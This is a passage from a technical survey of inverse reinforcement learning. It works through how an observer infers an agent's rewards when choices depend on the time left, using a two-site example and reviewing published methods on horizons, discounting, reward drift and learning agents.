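3. Work forward from the start. Let $D_k(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ with $k$ decisions left. Then
$$D_{k-1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} D_k(s)\,\pi_k(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$
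4. Compute how often the agent should meet each feature in a lifetime, and subtract this from the average in the records, $\tilde f$:
$$\tilde f - \sum_{k=1}^{T} \sum_{s,a} D_k(s)\,\pi_k(a \mid s)\,\phi(s,a).$$
5. Raise the weight of each feature that the agents met more often than predicted, lower the others, and return to step 2.

A version that ignored the time left would store one policy instead of $T$. In a deterministic environment, the difference in step 4 is also the direction in which the probability of the records rises fastest, so the search ends at the weights that make the records most likely.

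In the two-site example, the three features are staying at the near site, travelling, and staying at the far site, and their weights are the rewards. Suppose the observer has records of many agents that started at the near site with four decisions left. We can fix the near site's reward at 1, since the observer can't recover the constant.

| Trip reward | Far-site reward | Stays at near site | Trips | Stays at far site |
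|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first guess) | 1 (first guess) | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 2.84 |
| −2 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 2.73 |
| Records | | 0.31 | 0.96 | 2.73 |

With the first guess, the agent is indifferent and its five possible lives (traveling at one of the four decisions or never) are equally likely. The recorded agents spent much more time at the far site than this guess predicts, so the first adjustment raises the far site's reward. Agents must make the trip to spend time there, so the adjustment also slightly raises the trip's reward, moving it away from its true value of −2. Once the far site's reward is about right, the model predicts too many trips and the search lowers the trip's reward again.

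The penalty for the trip depends on the 4 per cent of agents who never travel. In a sample of 100 lives, the observer would expect about four. If there were two, the estimated reward for the trip would be about −1.3, and if there were eight, it would be about −2.7, even if the others left at exactly the expected times.

### Priors and two-step methods

A single best estimate hides this uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead start from a prior distribution over rewards and update it with the likelihood of each observed choice. With a clock, the likelihood of a choice depends on the time left:

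$$p(r \mid \text{records}) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_i \pi_{k_i}(a_i \mid s_i;\, r).$$

Suppose the observer knows the rewards at both sites but thinks the trip's reward is equally likely to be −2 or −5. Seeing an agent stay at the near site with four decisions left raises the probability of −5 from 50 to 76 per cent. Seeing it stay at its last decision raises the probability only to 51 per cent, because almost all agents stay then. With ten decisions left, about 14 per cent of agents stay under either reward, so the observer learns practically nothing from seeing one stay. The most informative single observation would be a trip at the last decision, which is 19 times as likely under −2 as under −5, but few agents make one.

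If two rewards explain the behaviour equally well, such as a dislike of the journey and an attachment to the near site, their relative probabilities are the same in the posterior as in the prior. The observer can therefore see which conclusions come from the data and which from prior beliefs, provided that both rewards had some probability in the prior.

Both methods solve the agent's whole planning problem again for every candidate reward. In economics, *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) avoids this by first estimating the choice probabilities and then converting them into differences in value. The rewards then follow directly from the equations that link them to these values.

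Inverting the two-site example was a calculation of this type. If 5 of 100 agents travel with one decision left and 26 of 100 with two, the estimated log-odds are −2.94 and −1.05, and the formula gives 1.95 for the far site's advantage, close to the true 2. If only 3 travel with one decision left, the estimate rises to 2.46. If none do, the log-odds are infinite and the method gives no answer. The chance of this is less than 1 per cent with 100 agents but 38 per cent with 20.

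A common remedy is to smooth the first step, for instance by assuming that the log-odds change gradually with the time left. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can flatten the sharp change near the end that carries most of the information.

### What happens without the clock

An observer with few records can misjudge agents' preferences by combining all the records and ignoring the time left. Suppose the records contain equally many choices at the near site from agents with one, two, three and four decisions left. These agents travel 5, 26, 66 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively, or 45 per cent overall. An observer who treats this as one repeated choice would infer from the log-odds of −0.21 that the agents are nearly indifferent, with a slight preference for staying. But none of them is close to indifferent, since the true value of travelling minus that of staying is −3,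 −1.05, 0.65 and 1.58, respectively.

The result also depends on which agents were recorded. If all the agents started at the near site with four decisions left, most of the recorded choices would be early, because few agents stay there for long. The agents would travel in 75 per cent of the recorded choices, and the same observer would infer a clear preference for travelling, although the agents' rewards are the same.

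Using a planning model without a deadline doesn't solve the problem. If the observer knows the rewards at the sites and assumes that the agents live forever and discount the future, a travel rate of 45 per cent implies that the reward for the trip is −0.6 with a discount factor of 0.5 and −11.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. A discount factor of about 0.67 would give the correct −2, but only by luck, and the model would still predict a travel rate of 45 per cent for every agent.

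If the records include the time left, comparing the models' predictions reveals the mistake. The pooled model gives the agents' actual choices a geometric mean probability of 50.3 per cent, barely better than a coin toss, while the model that includes the time left gives them 63 per cent.

### The cost of keeping the clock

Keeping track of time divides the records among more cases. An environment with 25 states and a horizon of 15 has up to 375 combinations of state and time left, and an observer who estimates the choice probabilities separately needs enough records in each. Some combinations are much less informative than others. To estimate the far site's advantage with a standard error of 0.1, an observer who uses agents with one and two decisions left needs about 2,500 choices at each lifetime, because trips at the last decision are so rare that their log-odds are hard to estimate. An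 observer who uses agents with two and three decisions left needs only about 730 at each.

Searching for the rewards directly wastes less data. If the running reward is time-homogeneous, choices at every remaining lifetime help to estimate the same few weights, so accounting for the time left requires more computation but adds no unknowns. An observer can also pool data from the remaining lifetimes at which behaviour no longer changes with the time left, which in the two-site example means five or more decisions left.

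The observer may also have to learn how the environment works. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much data this takes when the horizon is fixed. They study a perfect optimiser and try to find every reward that fits its behaviour, where the reward may vary with time and lies between −1 and 1. Each sample shows where one action leads, and the observer may choose the state, the action and the time. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

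$$\frac{T^3 n m}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\ln \frac{1}{\delta} + n\right)$$

if the transition probabilities can change with time. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable distance between the true set of rewards and the estimated one, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of exceeding it. If the transition probabilities stay the same, $T^2$ replaces $T^3$. Doubling the horizon thus multiplies the required data by eight in the first case and by four in the second.

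Two of the factors of $T$ arise because a mistake about where an action leads affects everything the agent can earn afterwards. The resulting error can be proportional to the remaining lifetime, and halving an error takes four times as many samples. The third factor appears when the observer has to learn separate transition probabilities for each time. Metelli and colleagues prove that sampling every combination equally often is the best possible method, up to logarithmic factors.

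These figures assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy and can test any action at any time, which is rarely possible in studies of people. But the bound is for the worst possible environment, and many environments will be easier.

They also found that time-homogeneous rewards can be hard to estimate. In their example, an agent takes one action with two decisions left and a different one with one left, although the two actions lead to almost the same places. If the reward is constant over time, the agent must choose the first action for the small difference in where it leads. An observer who gets the direction of that difference wrong will conclude that the wrong state is better. However small this error in the transition probabilities is, the set of possible rewards moves by at least a quarter of a unit.

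The assumption that makes rewards identifiable can therefore make the estimates fragile. Metelli and colleagues caution that the example applies to methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then look for every reward that fits. The example does not prove that restricted rewards cannot be learned.

### Misjudging the end by one step

Now suppose the observer can track time but is wrong about when the horizon ends. An employer, for example, may believe that its staff will retire at 65 when they plan to retire at 66. In the two-site example, an observer who makes this mistake sees 26 per cent of agents travel at what looks like their last decision, 66 per cent when they appear to have two decisions left, and 83 per cent when they appear to have three.

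The observer still finds that the far site gives 2 more reward per step, because the formula for that difference compares adjacent lifetimes, which are still adjacent. But the estimated reward for the trip is −0.05 instead of −2. An observer who makes the opposite mistake and thinks the agents have one more decision than they do would estimate it as about −4.

Both mistaken models fit perfectly, so more records of the same kind would not reveal the error. The overlooked decision acts like a terminal reward. Having one more decision is worth 1.05 at the near site and 3 at the far site, and the observer adds the difference, 1.95, to its estimate of the reward for the trip. Uncertainty about when the choices end is therefore another reason an observer may be unable to tell a preference about the final state from a reward along the way. Asking people when they expect to stop may help more than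 recording more of their choices.

### Assuming a shorter planning horizon on purpose

Some IRL methods deliberately assume that the agent plans only a few steps ahead, even when it plans further. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) introduced receding-horizon IRL mainly to save computation. The method models the expert as an agent that, at each step, plans over the next $h$ steps and is more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value. It then searches for the reward that would make this agent behave like the expert. At $h = 0$, the method only imitates, assigning a preference to each action in each state, and at a very large $h$ it becomes ordinary IRL.

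They tested it in a 30-by-30 grid with coloured cells. The expert received a reward of 1 for reaching a blue cell and −10 for entering a red, green or purple one. After four demonstrations, they tested each method from two new starting places, and then from an old starting place with the goal moved. The table gives the number of obstacles hit with each method.

| Method | First new start | Second new start | New goal | Training time |
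|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (imitation) | 1 | 4 | Failed | 0.27 s |
| $h = 0$ | Failed | Failed | Failed | 0.40 s |
| $h = 1$ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 s |
| $h = 6$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 s |
| $h = 45$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 s |

Even one step of planning let the method reach the goal every time. But the comparison is small, and the methods had different information. The planners with short windows could use the distance to the nearest cell of each colour, while the one with $h = 45$ used only the colour of the current cell.

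The planners with short horizons succeeded because their fitted rewards already included some of the value of future rewards. With $h = 6$, the learned reward rose smoothly toward the goal, like the expert's value function, whereas the expert's real reward changed abruptly from cell to cell. MacGlashan and Littman explain that with $h = 1$, a reward shaped like the value function can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. Such a reward is useful for steering a machine through a similar task, but treating it as what the expert wants would mistake value for reward, the error that Marklund and colleagues describe.

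In the two-site example, an observer who assumed that agents with four decisions left consider only the present step would attribute their log-odds of 1.58 entirely to the trip. The observer would estimate the trip's reward as 2.58, when the agents actually lose 2 by making it.

### When a shorter horizon fits better

A short horizon can also reduce errors when data are scarce. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) compare the errors from a longer horizon to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits chance features of a small sample and then predicts badly. Their expert has a true discount factor $\gamma_0$, and the observer fits the reward with a discount factor $\hat\gamma$ that may be smaller, which shortens the horizon. They argue that more policies can be optimal for some reward when the agent looks further ahead, so a longer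 horizon gives the observer more ways to fit a small sample by chance.

Their theorem limits how much the fitted policy can lose compared with the expert's. It is easier to read in terms of the effective horizons $h_0 = 1/(1-\gamma_0)$ and $h = 1/(1-\hat\gamma)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the loss is at most

$$2h^2 \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N} \ln \frac{n\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; (h_0 - h),$$

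where $N$ is the number of recorded choices and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The first term grows with the assumed horizon and shrinks with more data. The second is the price of looking less far ahead than the expert does, and disappears when $h = h_0$. The sum may therefore be smallest somewhere in between.

The theorem gives only weak support for this conclusion. With a true discount factor of 0.99, the worst policy cannot lose more than 100. With 100 recorded choices in 100 states and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is above 99 for every assumed discount factor, so it excludes almost nothing. The proof also seems to have a gap, because the estimation error in the appendix grows with the square root of $N$, while the one in the theorem shrinks as $N$ grows. The number of possible policies rises with the horizon only if the action with the highest immediate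 reward in each state is held fixed. If any action could have the highest immediate reward, an agent that never looked ahead could follow any policy.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four tasks, with nine actions per state and a 10 per cent chance of a random move:

| Task | Grid | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 by 10 | 4 goal cells |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 by 15 | 6 goal cells |
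| Objectworld-linear | 10 by 10 | Cells with coloured objects, paying 3 or 1 |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 by 10 | Gains or losses that depend on which colours are nearby |

They chose the discount factor by cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from the fitting. For each of 20 candidate discount factors between 0 and the true 0.99, they fitted rewards to 80 per cent of the expert's recorded choices. They then kept the candidate whose policy disagreed with the expert least often on the remaining 20 per cent. Each task had ten randomly generated environments.

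In all four tasks and with every amount of data, a discount factor below the true one gave the fewest disagreements. When data were limited, the number of disagreements usually fell and then rose sharply as the assumed horizon grew. Choosing the discount factor by cross-validation did almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and consistently better than using the true discount factor.

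The best discount factor was high when data were very scarce, fell as the amount of data grew, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few records the observer needs a long horizon to extend the expert's choices to neighbouring states, and that overfitting becomes the main concern only when there are more records.

The search considered no discount factors above the true one, so it could not have found that a longer horizon was better. The linear programming method, based on Ng and Russell's, also treats a state without records as having no future, which may distort the fit more when the assumed horizon is long. A maximum entropy method without this feature gave similar results, with a best horizon below the true 20 steps. But the researchers kept the total number of recorded steps fixed in that test, so shorter horizons came with more trajectories from different random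 starting places. This may explain part of the shorter horizons' advantage.

All these tests measured how often the fitted policy agreed with the expert's, but the two can agree in every state even when the estimated reward is wrong. The expert also followed the same policy throughout and never approached a deadline. The results are good evidence that assuming a shorter horizon can improve predictions from small samples. They don't show that it improves estimates of what an agent wants, and the two-site example suggests that it can make them worse.

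### Where a discount factor can replace a horizon

Xu and colleagues treat the discount factor and the horizon as interchangeable, because both determine how much the future counts. For agents who all have the same number of decisions left, this can work. With the true rewards of the two-site example, a soft-optimal agent that lives forever travels as often as an agent with a deadline if it has the following discount factor:

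| Decisions left | Chance of travelling | Matching discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 0.95 |

No single discount factor matches all four rows. An observer who fitted a separate factor to each group would conclude that the agents became less and less patient, even though they did not discount.

Different discount factors can still provide useful evidence if several agents share a reward. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues showed that two such agents can be enough to infer the reward when the observer knows their discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the case where the observer does not know them. In one of their examples, doctors all want intensive-care patients to breathe unaided but differ in how quickly they take patients off a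 ventilator. A doctor who gives more weight to immediate changes in the patient will do so faster.

In the two-site example, the true rewards are −2 for the trip and 3 for the far site. Two soft-optimal agents that live forever, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, would then travel 22 and 78 per cent of the time. An observer who wrongly assumes discount factors of 0.5 and 0.6 would infer rewards of −9.1 and 10.1 from the same behaviour, and these fit just as well as the true ones. For every pair of different discount factors, some set of rewards fits the behaviour.

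Yao and colleagues found the same in a small test environment where the agents weighed the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. They tried pairs of discount factors for two experts, at intervals of 0.01, and for every pair exactly one reward fitted, apart from the constant. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised badly, with an error above 0.5 in new tasks.

With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in this environment and in two others. In one of those two, the experts chose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away, and in the other they risked falling off a cliff to reach a large reward. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, each additional expert adds $nm$ equations but only $n$ unknown values and one unknown discount factor, so wrong discount factors soon produce contradictions.

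Three agents would not be enough to infer the rewards at the two sites, and neither would any larger number. The agents have a choice only at the near site, so the observer learns one number from each additional agent, its chance of travelling, but also has one more unknown, its discount factor. If the agents instead have different lifetimes that the observer knows, each new lifetime provides a number without adding an unknown, and two lifetimes are enough.

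In larger environments, unknown discount factors also complicate the calculation. When the discount factor is known and the reward is a weighted sum of features, matching the feature counts and maximising the likelihood give the same answer. Yao and colleagues prove that this equivalence fails when the discount factors are unknown, so maximising the likelihood may miss the solution that reproduces the experts' behaviour. They instead search over discount factors in an outer loop and fit the reward in an inner one, using earlier trials to choose which discount factors to try next. In the small environment this took at most about 100 trials, while checking every combination for three experts would have taken about a million.

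They also developed a version for perfect optimisers. It recovered the order of the experts' discount factors but not their values, which it estimated as 0, 0.35 and 1 in the small environment. This would be enough to tell which doctor puts the most weight on the short term, but not how much more. Both versions learned rewards that generally transferred well to similar tasks, although the soft-optimal version had an average error of 0.21 in the small environment.

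The finding about three experts came from exact policies in three environments that the researchers designed. When policies are estimated from data, the observer must accept approximate fits, and Yao and colleagues note that this allows more combinations of rewards and discount factors than their theory suggests.

### Inferring how far ahead an agent plans

Planning depth can also be an unknown in its own right. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that an agent runs a step-by-step planning procedure and stops when its budget runs out. The budget might be the number of steps it looks ahead or the number of possible continuations it examines. If $b$ is the budget, the probability of an agent's choices is

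$$\sum_b p(b) \prod_i \pi^{(b)}(a_i \mid s_i;\, r),$$

and the observer estimates the reward and the distribution of budgets together. A standard soft-optimal model would explain all the mistakes as random noise around the best choice. Here an agent can make systematic mistakes because it stopped planning too soon.

Jacob and colleagues tested the model on routes through a maze-like environment, on what people say in a communication game, and on human chess moves. It predicted behaviour as well as or better than models with random noise, and the inferred budgets were related to measures such as the chess players' skill. This relation suggests that the budgets measure something about the players and don't merely improve the fit.

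In the two-site example, an agent with ten decisions left travels 66 per cent of the time if it plans three decisions ahead and 86 per cent of the time if it plans to the end. Such a model can use this difference to infer how far ahead the agent plans. If the observer knows the rewards, about 25 choices made with ten decisions left would usually make the correct depth 20 times as likely as the other.

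If the rewards are unknown, the observer cannot tell whether agents are short-sighted by watching only those with ten decisions left, because a less attractive far site could also explain a rate of 66 per cent. The observer needs records of agents with several different numbers of decisions left, to see whether the chance of travelling abruptly stops changing, as it does for the short-sighted agent, or levels off gradually.

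### Inferring preferences from a single state

In the extreme case, the observer sees no choices at all. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where a person has been living and finds an unbroken vase. The robot's instructions don't mention the vase. But the person would probably have knocked it over by now if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer that it should avoid breaking it.

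Their method uses the maximum-causal-entropy model. For each possible reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the observed state $s$:

$$p(s \mid r) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s} p(s_{\text{start}}) \prod_{k=1}^{T} \pi_k(a_k \mid s_k;\, r)\, P(s_{k-1} \mid s_k, a_k), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The calculation needs a value for $T$, the number of steps the person has been acting. An intact vase is weak evidence about her preferences if she arrived a minute ago, and much stronger evidence if she has lived there for a year.

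At the two sites, the time the observer assumes the agent had can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the observer knows that an agent started at the near site and finds it still there at the end of its life. The observer considers whether the agent has the usual rewards of 1, −2 and 3 or is indifferent and receives 1 whatever it does.

| Length of life | Still at near site, usual rewards | Still at near site, indifferent |
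|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 71% | 33% |
| 3 | 24% | 25% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 17% |

If the agent has time for only one or two decisions, its final location makes the usual rewards about twice as likely as indifference, because the trip to the far site was not worth making in the time available. With three decisions, the location hardly helps to distinguish the usual rewards from indifference. With five, it makes indifference nearly 30 times as likely as the usual rewards, since an agent that wanted the far site would almost certainly have gone there.

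## Telling a nearing end from changing tastes, impatience, learning and risk attitudes

The methods above assume that an agent's choices vary with its remaining lifetime because it plans toward the end. But the agent also gets older, may tire of what it used to enjoy, and learns how its surroundings work. If every agent in the records has the same horizon, the steps it has taken and the steps it has left always add up to the same number, so we can't tell from the records whether its choices change because of its age or because its end is near.

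Suppose that all the recorded agents started at the near site with four decisions to make, and that they travel 83, 66, 26 and 5 per cent of the time at their first, second, third and fourth decisions. These figures fit agents that plan ahead with the usual rewards. They also fit agents that never look ahead, but enjoy the journey when young and come to dislike it as they age. To separate the two explanations, the observer needs agents with different horizons. The table shows how often each kind of agent would travel if the observer met it at the near site after exactly three steps.

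| Horizon | Decisions left | Planning agent | Ageing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 2 | 26% | 5% |
| 6 | 3 | 66% | 5% |
| 7 | 4 | 83% | 5% |

The observer could also compare agents that are all making their last decision, after zero, one, two or three earlier steps. The planning agents would travel 5 per cent of the time in every case, while the ageing agents would travel 83, 66, 26 and 5 per cent of the time, respectively.

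Such data can be hard to find. Only about one in 390 planning agents with a horizon of seven would still be at the near site after three steps, so an experimenter might have to hold agents there. The comparison also assumes that agents with different horizons have the same tastes. People who intend to work until 70 may like their jobs more than those who intend to stop at 60. Assigning horizons at random would avoid this problem.

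### Tastes that change

Reward drift is a real change in what the agent wants. If the reward can change freely, it can fit any policy, so methods for detecting drift have to restrict how it changes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* looks for the fewest periods of constant reward, working backward from the end as described earlier.

The algorithm can safely work backward because what happens after a period never affects whether a single reward can explain the choices within it. If later rewards make some states more valuable, potential shaping within the period can offset the difference. The paper's proof adjusts only the last step, which would make the reward vary within the period, but shaping every step by the same function fixes this. The algorithm extends each period as far back as it can, so it dates each change as early as the choices allow, though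 later dates may fit equally well.

For the agent whose near-site reward rises from 1 to 2 for its last two decisions, the algorithm correctly finds one change, with two decisions left. But the agent would make the same choices if its tastes changed only at the last decision, so that the far site lost its whole advantage and the trip yielded 4 less than staying.

The algorithm can also report a change where there was none. It would do so for the agent that plans at most three decisions ahead, because that agent fails the test for a time-homogeneous reward.

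Tastes may drift gradually instead of jumping. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, treat an animal's reward as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a fixed reward to every place:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_j \alpha_{j,t}\, u_j(s), \qquad \alpha_{j,t} = \alpha_{j,t-1} + \text{a small random change}.$$

The maps $u_j$ stay the same while their weights $\alpha_{j,t}$ drift. The method alternates between fitting the maps and fitting the weights.

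Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to other researchers' recordings of two groups of ten mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could drink at one end point. The other was not thirsty and had no water in the maze. From 200 trips by the thirsty mice, the method recovered one map that assigned reward to the water and another that assigned it to the way home. The water was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds, which Ashwood and colleagues attribute to satiation and fatigue. For the other mice, the method recovered an "explore" map, in which much of the maze was rewarding and home was unrewarding. These mice also found home more attractive as a trip went on. For both groups, the method predicted unseen trips much better than two methods that assume a constant reward.

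The thirsty mice may have wanted a drink and then their nest from the start, without any change in tastes. The model's state includes a mouse's location but not whether it has drunk, so a mouse that drinks and then heads home looks like one whose tastes have changed. Six seconds also seems a short time for a mouse to tire. The researchers had selected similar trips, so many of the mice may have reached the water at about the same moment. Comparing mice that drank early with mice that drank late could show whether home becomes more attractive with time or only after the drink.

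The model has no deadline either. In it, the mouse plans at each second as if its present tastes will last forever. The researchers did not compare it with a model in which the mouse has constant tastes and a planned return time.

An observer's findings can depend on whether the agent foresees changes in its own tastes. In the two-site example, an agent whose reward for the trip falls by 0.5 with each decision passes the test for a time-homogeneous reward if it expects the fall. It fails if it always expects its present tastes to last, because the estimates of the far site's advantage then differ (2.47, 2.27 and 2.04).

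Ashwood and colleagues have to choose the number of goal maps by trying several. *Efficient Reward Identification* instead searches for rewards that need as few maps as possible. It puts the rewards at all times side by side in a matrix and looks for the matrix with the lowest rank, which is the number of maps needed to build it. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the paper minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute for the rank.

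They tested this on a simulated agent in a grid whose interest in home and in water drifted at random. To see whether the inferred rewards would still predict its behaviour in new settings, they moved the agent to one grid with blocked paths and another with cells that were hard to leave. The table gives the log-likelihood of the agent's choices in these two grids, and values closer to zero are better.

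| Basis for the prediction | Blocked paths | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Fewest maps | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Copying the agent's old policy | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Drifting goal maps (Ashwood and colleagues) | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The method that assumes a constant reward made worse predictions than plain copying in both grids, even though the researchers gave it the true maps. Ignoring drift can therefore remove the main practical benefit of inferring a reward. But this evidence comes from a single simulated agent whose rewards consisted of two maps, as the best-performing method assumes.

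Giving the agent a second life of the same length can distinguish a horizon effect from reward drift. If its behavior changed only because the end was near, it will go back to behaving as it did at the start of its first life, but it won't if its tastes have changed for good.

### Impatience that upsets plans

The woman who declines the training course may want its benefits but keep putting it off. Psychologists often model such impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $d$ steps away the weight $1/(1 + \kappa d)$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more impatience. Unlike exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting isn't time-consistent, so the agent may abandon a plan it made earlier.

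*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of joining a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With $\kappa = 1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

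The agent's behavior then depends on how it deals with its own inconsistency. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so it joins and exercises. A naive agent wrongly expects to follow its plan, so it joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and doesn't join.

In the two-site example with $\kappa = 1$, waiting one step before leaving always looks better than leaving now. Leaving now gives −2 now and 3 at the next step, which is worth −0.5. Waiting gives 1 now and −2 at the next step, which is worth 0. Everything after that is the same. Four perfect optimisers with ten decisions would therefore do the following:

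| Agent | When it leaves the near site |
|---|---|
| No discounting | At once |
| Resolute | After one step, with nine decisions left |
| Sophisticated | After three steps, with seven decisions left |
| Naive | Never |

The naive agent keeps planning to leave at the next step, and drops the plan when it has only four decisions left. The sophisticated agent knows that it would stay if it still hadn't left with six decisions remaining, so it leaves with seven. With eight, nine or ten left, it prefers to wait because it knows it will leave with seven left. With eleven left, that wait would be too long, so it leaves at once.

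This pattern doesn't look like a horizon effect. Given the same rewards, an agent that discounts exponentially, or not at all, may stay when it has too little time and leave when it has enough, but more time never makes it switch from leaving to staying. The resolute agent's choice also depends on how many steps it has taken, as well as how many it has left. With nine decisions left, it leaves if it started with ten and stays if it started with nine. Skalse and Abate prove that naive and sophisticated agents need no such memory.

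The naive agent is harder to recognise because it looks like an agent that hates the journey. To tell them apart, an observer could offer both a free ticket that commits them to leaving at the next step, when they have ten decisions left. The naive agent would accept, since it plans to leave then anyway, and the agent that hates the journey would refuse. The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.42 for the ticket, because it expects to wait two steps longer without it. An agent that discounts exponentially never gains from restricting its own later choices.

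Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer preferences and impatience together. Their agent scores an action in state $s$, at a delay of $d$ steps from the moment of planning, by

$$EU_{s,d}(a) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa d}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}(a')\big],$$

where $U$ is its reward. A naive agent predicts its next action $a'$ as if its later self will still count delays from today. A sophisticated agent predicts $a'$ correctly, with the delay reset to zero. The observer starts with a prior over rewards, beliefs, impatience and noise, and updates all of them from the observed actions.

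In their example, people walk through a small town to eat at a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. A naive person sets out for the café but stops at the doughnut shop on the way, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The researchers then considered a person who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the long route. Their model gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as a random mistake.

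Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought that the person preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of 7 points, but with 50 people that is only about one standard error, so the result is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. A different group without this background more often suggested that the walker didn't know which shops were open or preferred one branch of the doughnut chain. The model's ranking agreed. These experiments show that the method's conclusions resemble people's, but people may also be wrong about what others want, and Evans and colleagues call for better standards of comparison.

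Other researchers have tried to infer the discount function itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl assume that the observer already knows the reward and sees when the agent switches from one action to another. Both actions must be equally good at the moment of a switch, so the method searches for discount parameters that bring their values as close together as possible at every recorded switch.

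Schultheis and colleagues model an agent that measures all delays from a fixed starting date, which makes it resolute. Its discount function can also represent the chance that the task is still going on. In one of two simulated tasks, the agent spends its income at first and later begins to invest. A nearing deadline would usually cause the opposite switch, so the direction of the switch is some evidence against a deadline. They tested their method on simulated switching times, with no data from people, and its error was lowest near the true parameters. Each switch gives the observer only one equation, so if the rewards were unknown too, a different reward could often explain the same switch.

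Even an observer who knows how an agent discounts may be unable to tell from its choices what would be best for it if it were more patient. Suppose an agent at the near site has one decision left and gives rewards at the next step half weight. Staying has a reward of 1. If the trip has a reward of −4 and ending at the far site brings a bonus of 8, travelling is worth −4 + 4 = 0. Travelling is also worth 0 if the trip has a reward of 0 and there is no bonus. The agent travels 27 per cent of the time in both cases. Without discounting, travelling would be worth 4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a patient agent should travel in the first and stay in the second.

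Skalse and Abate prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers tasks of bounded length in which the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state. If the agent gives the next step a different weight from the one the observer wants to use, then for any reward there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but a different best policy under the observer's weight. The result holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated agents, even with unlimited data.

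The theorem covers tasks in which an agent can never return to a state, so the state must include the time, and the reward can change over time. It does not settle how much an observer could learn by assuming that the reward stays the same over time and watching agents with several different amounts of time left.

### Learning during the task

An agent's behaviour may also change because it learns what its options are worth. Suppose an agent in the two-site example at first believes the far site yields 1 a step. With four decisions left, it travels about 4 per cent of the time. Once it has visited the far site and found that it yields 3, it travels 83 per cent of the time at the start of each later life. An observer who ignored learning would conclude that the agent had developed a taste for the far site.

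Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied simulated agents that learn from experience. Each agent starts by valuing every action at zero, updates its estimates after each trajectory, and chooses soft-optimally based on them. The observer knows the learning rule and, for each possible reward, works out what the agent would have learned from its experience so far.

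A learner's choices can reveal more about its tastes than an expert's. In the smallest example, one action usually leads to an apple and the other usually leads to a banana. If the actions become so unreliable that each leads to either fruit half the time, an expert has no reason to prefer either action, so its choices reveal nothing about its tastes. A learner that gets a banana on its first try will tend to repeat the action if it prefers bananas and switch if it doesn't.

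Giles and Chan also built a task with four possible rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so an expert would behave identically under all of them and observing one could not reveal the true reward. After 500 trajectories from a learner whose choices were fairly consistent, an observer could identify the true reward with near certainty. This was possible because the learner's initial estimates were wrong by different amounts under each reward, and because the observer knew those estimates, which observers of real people seldom do.

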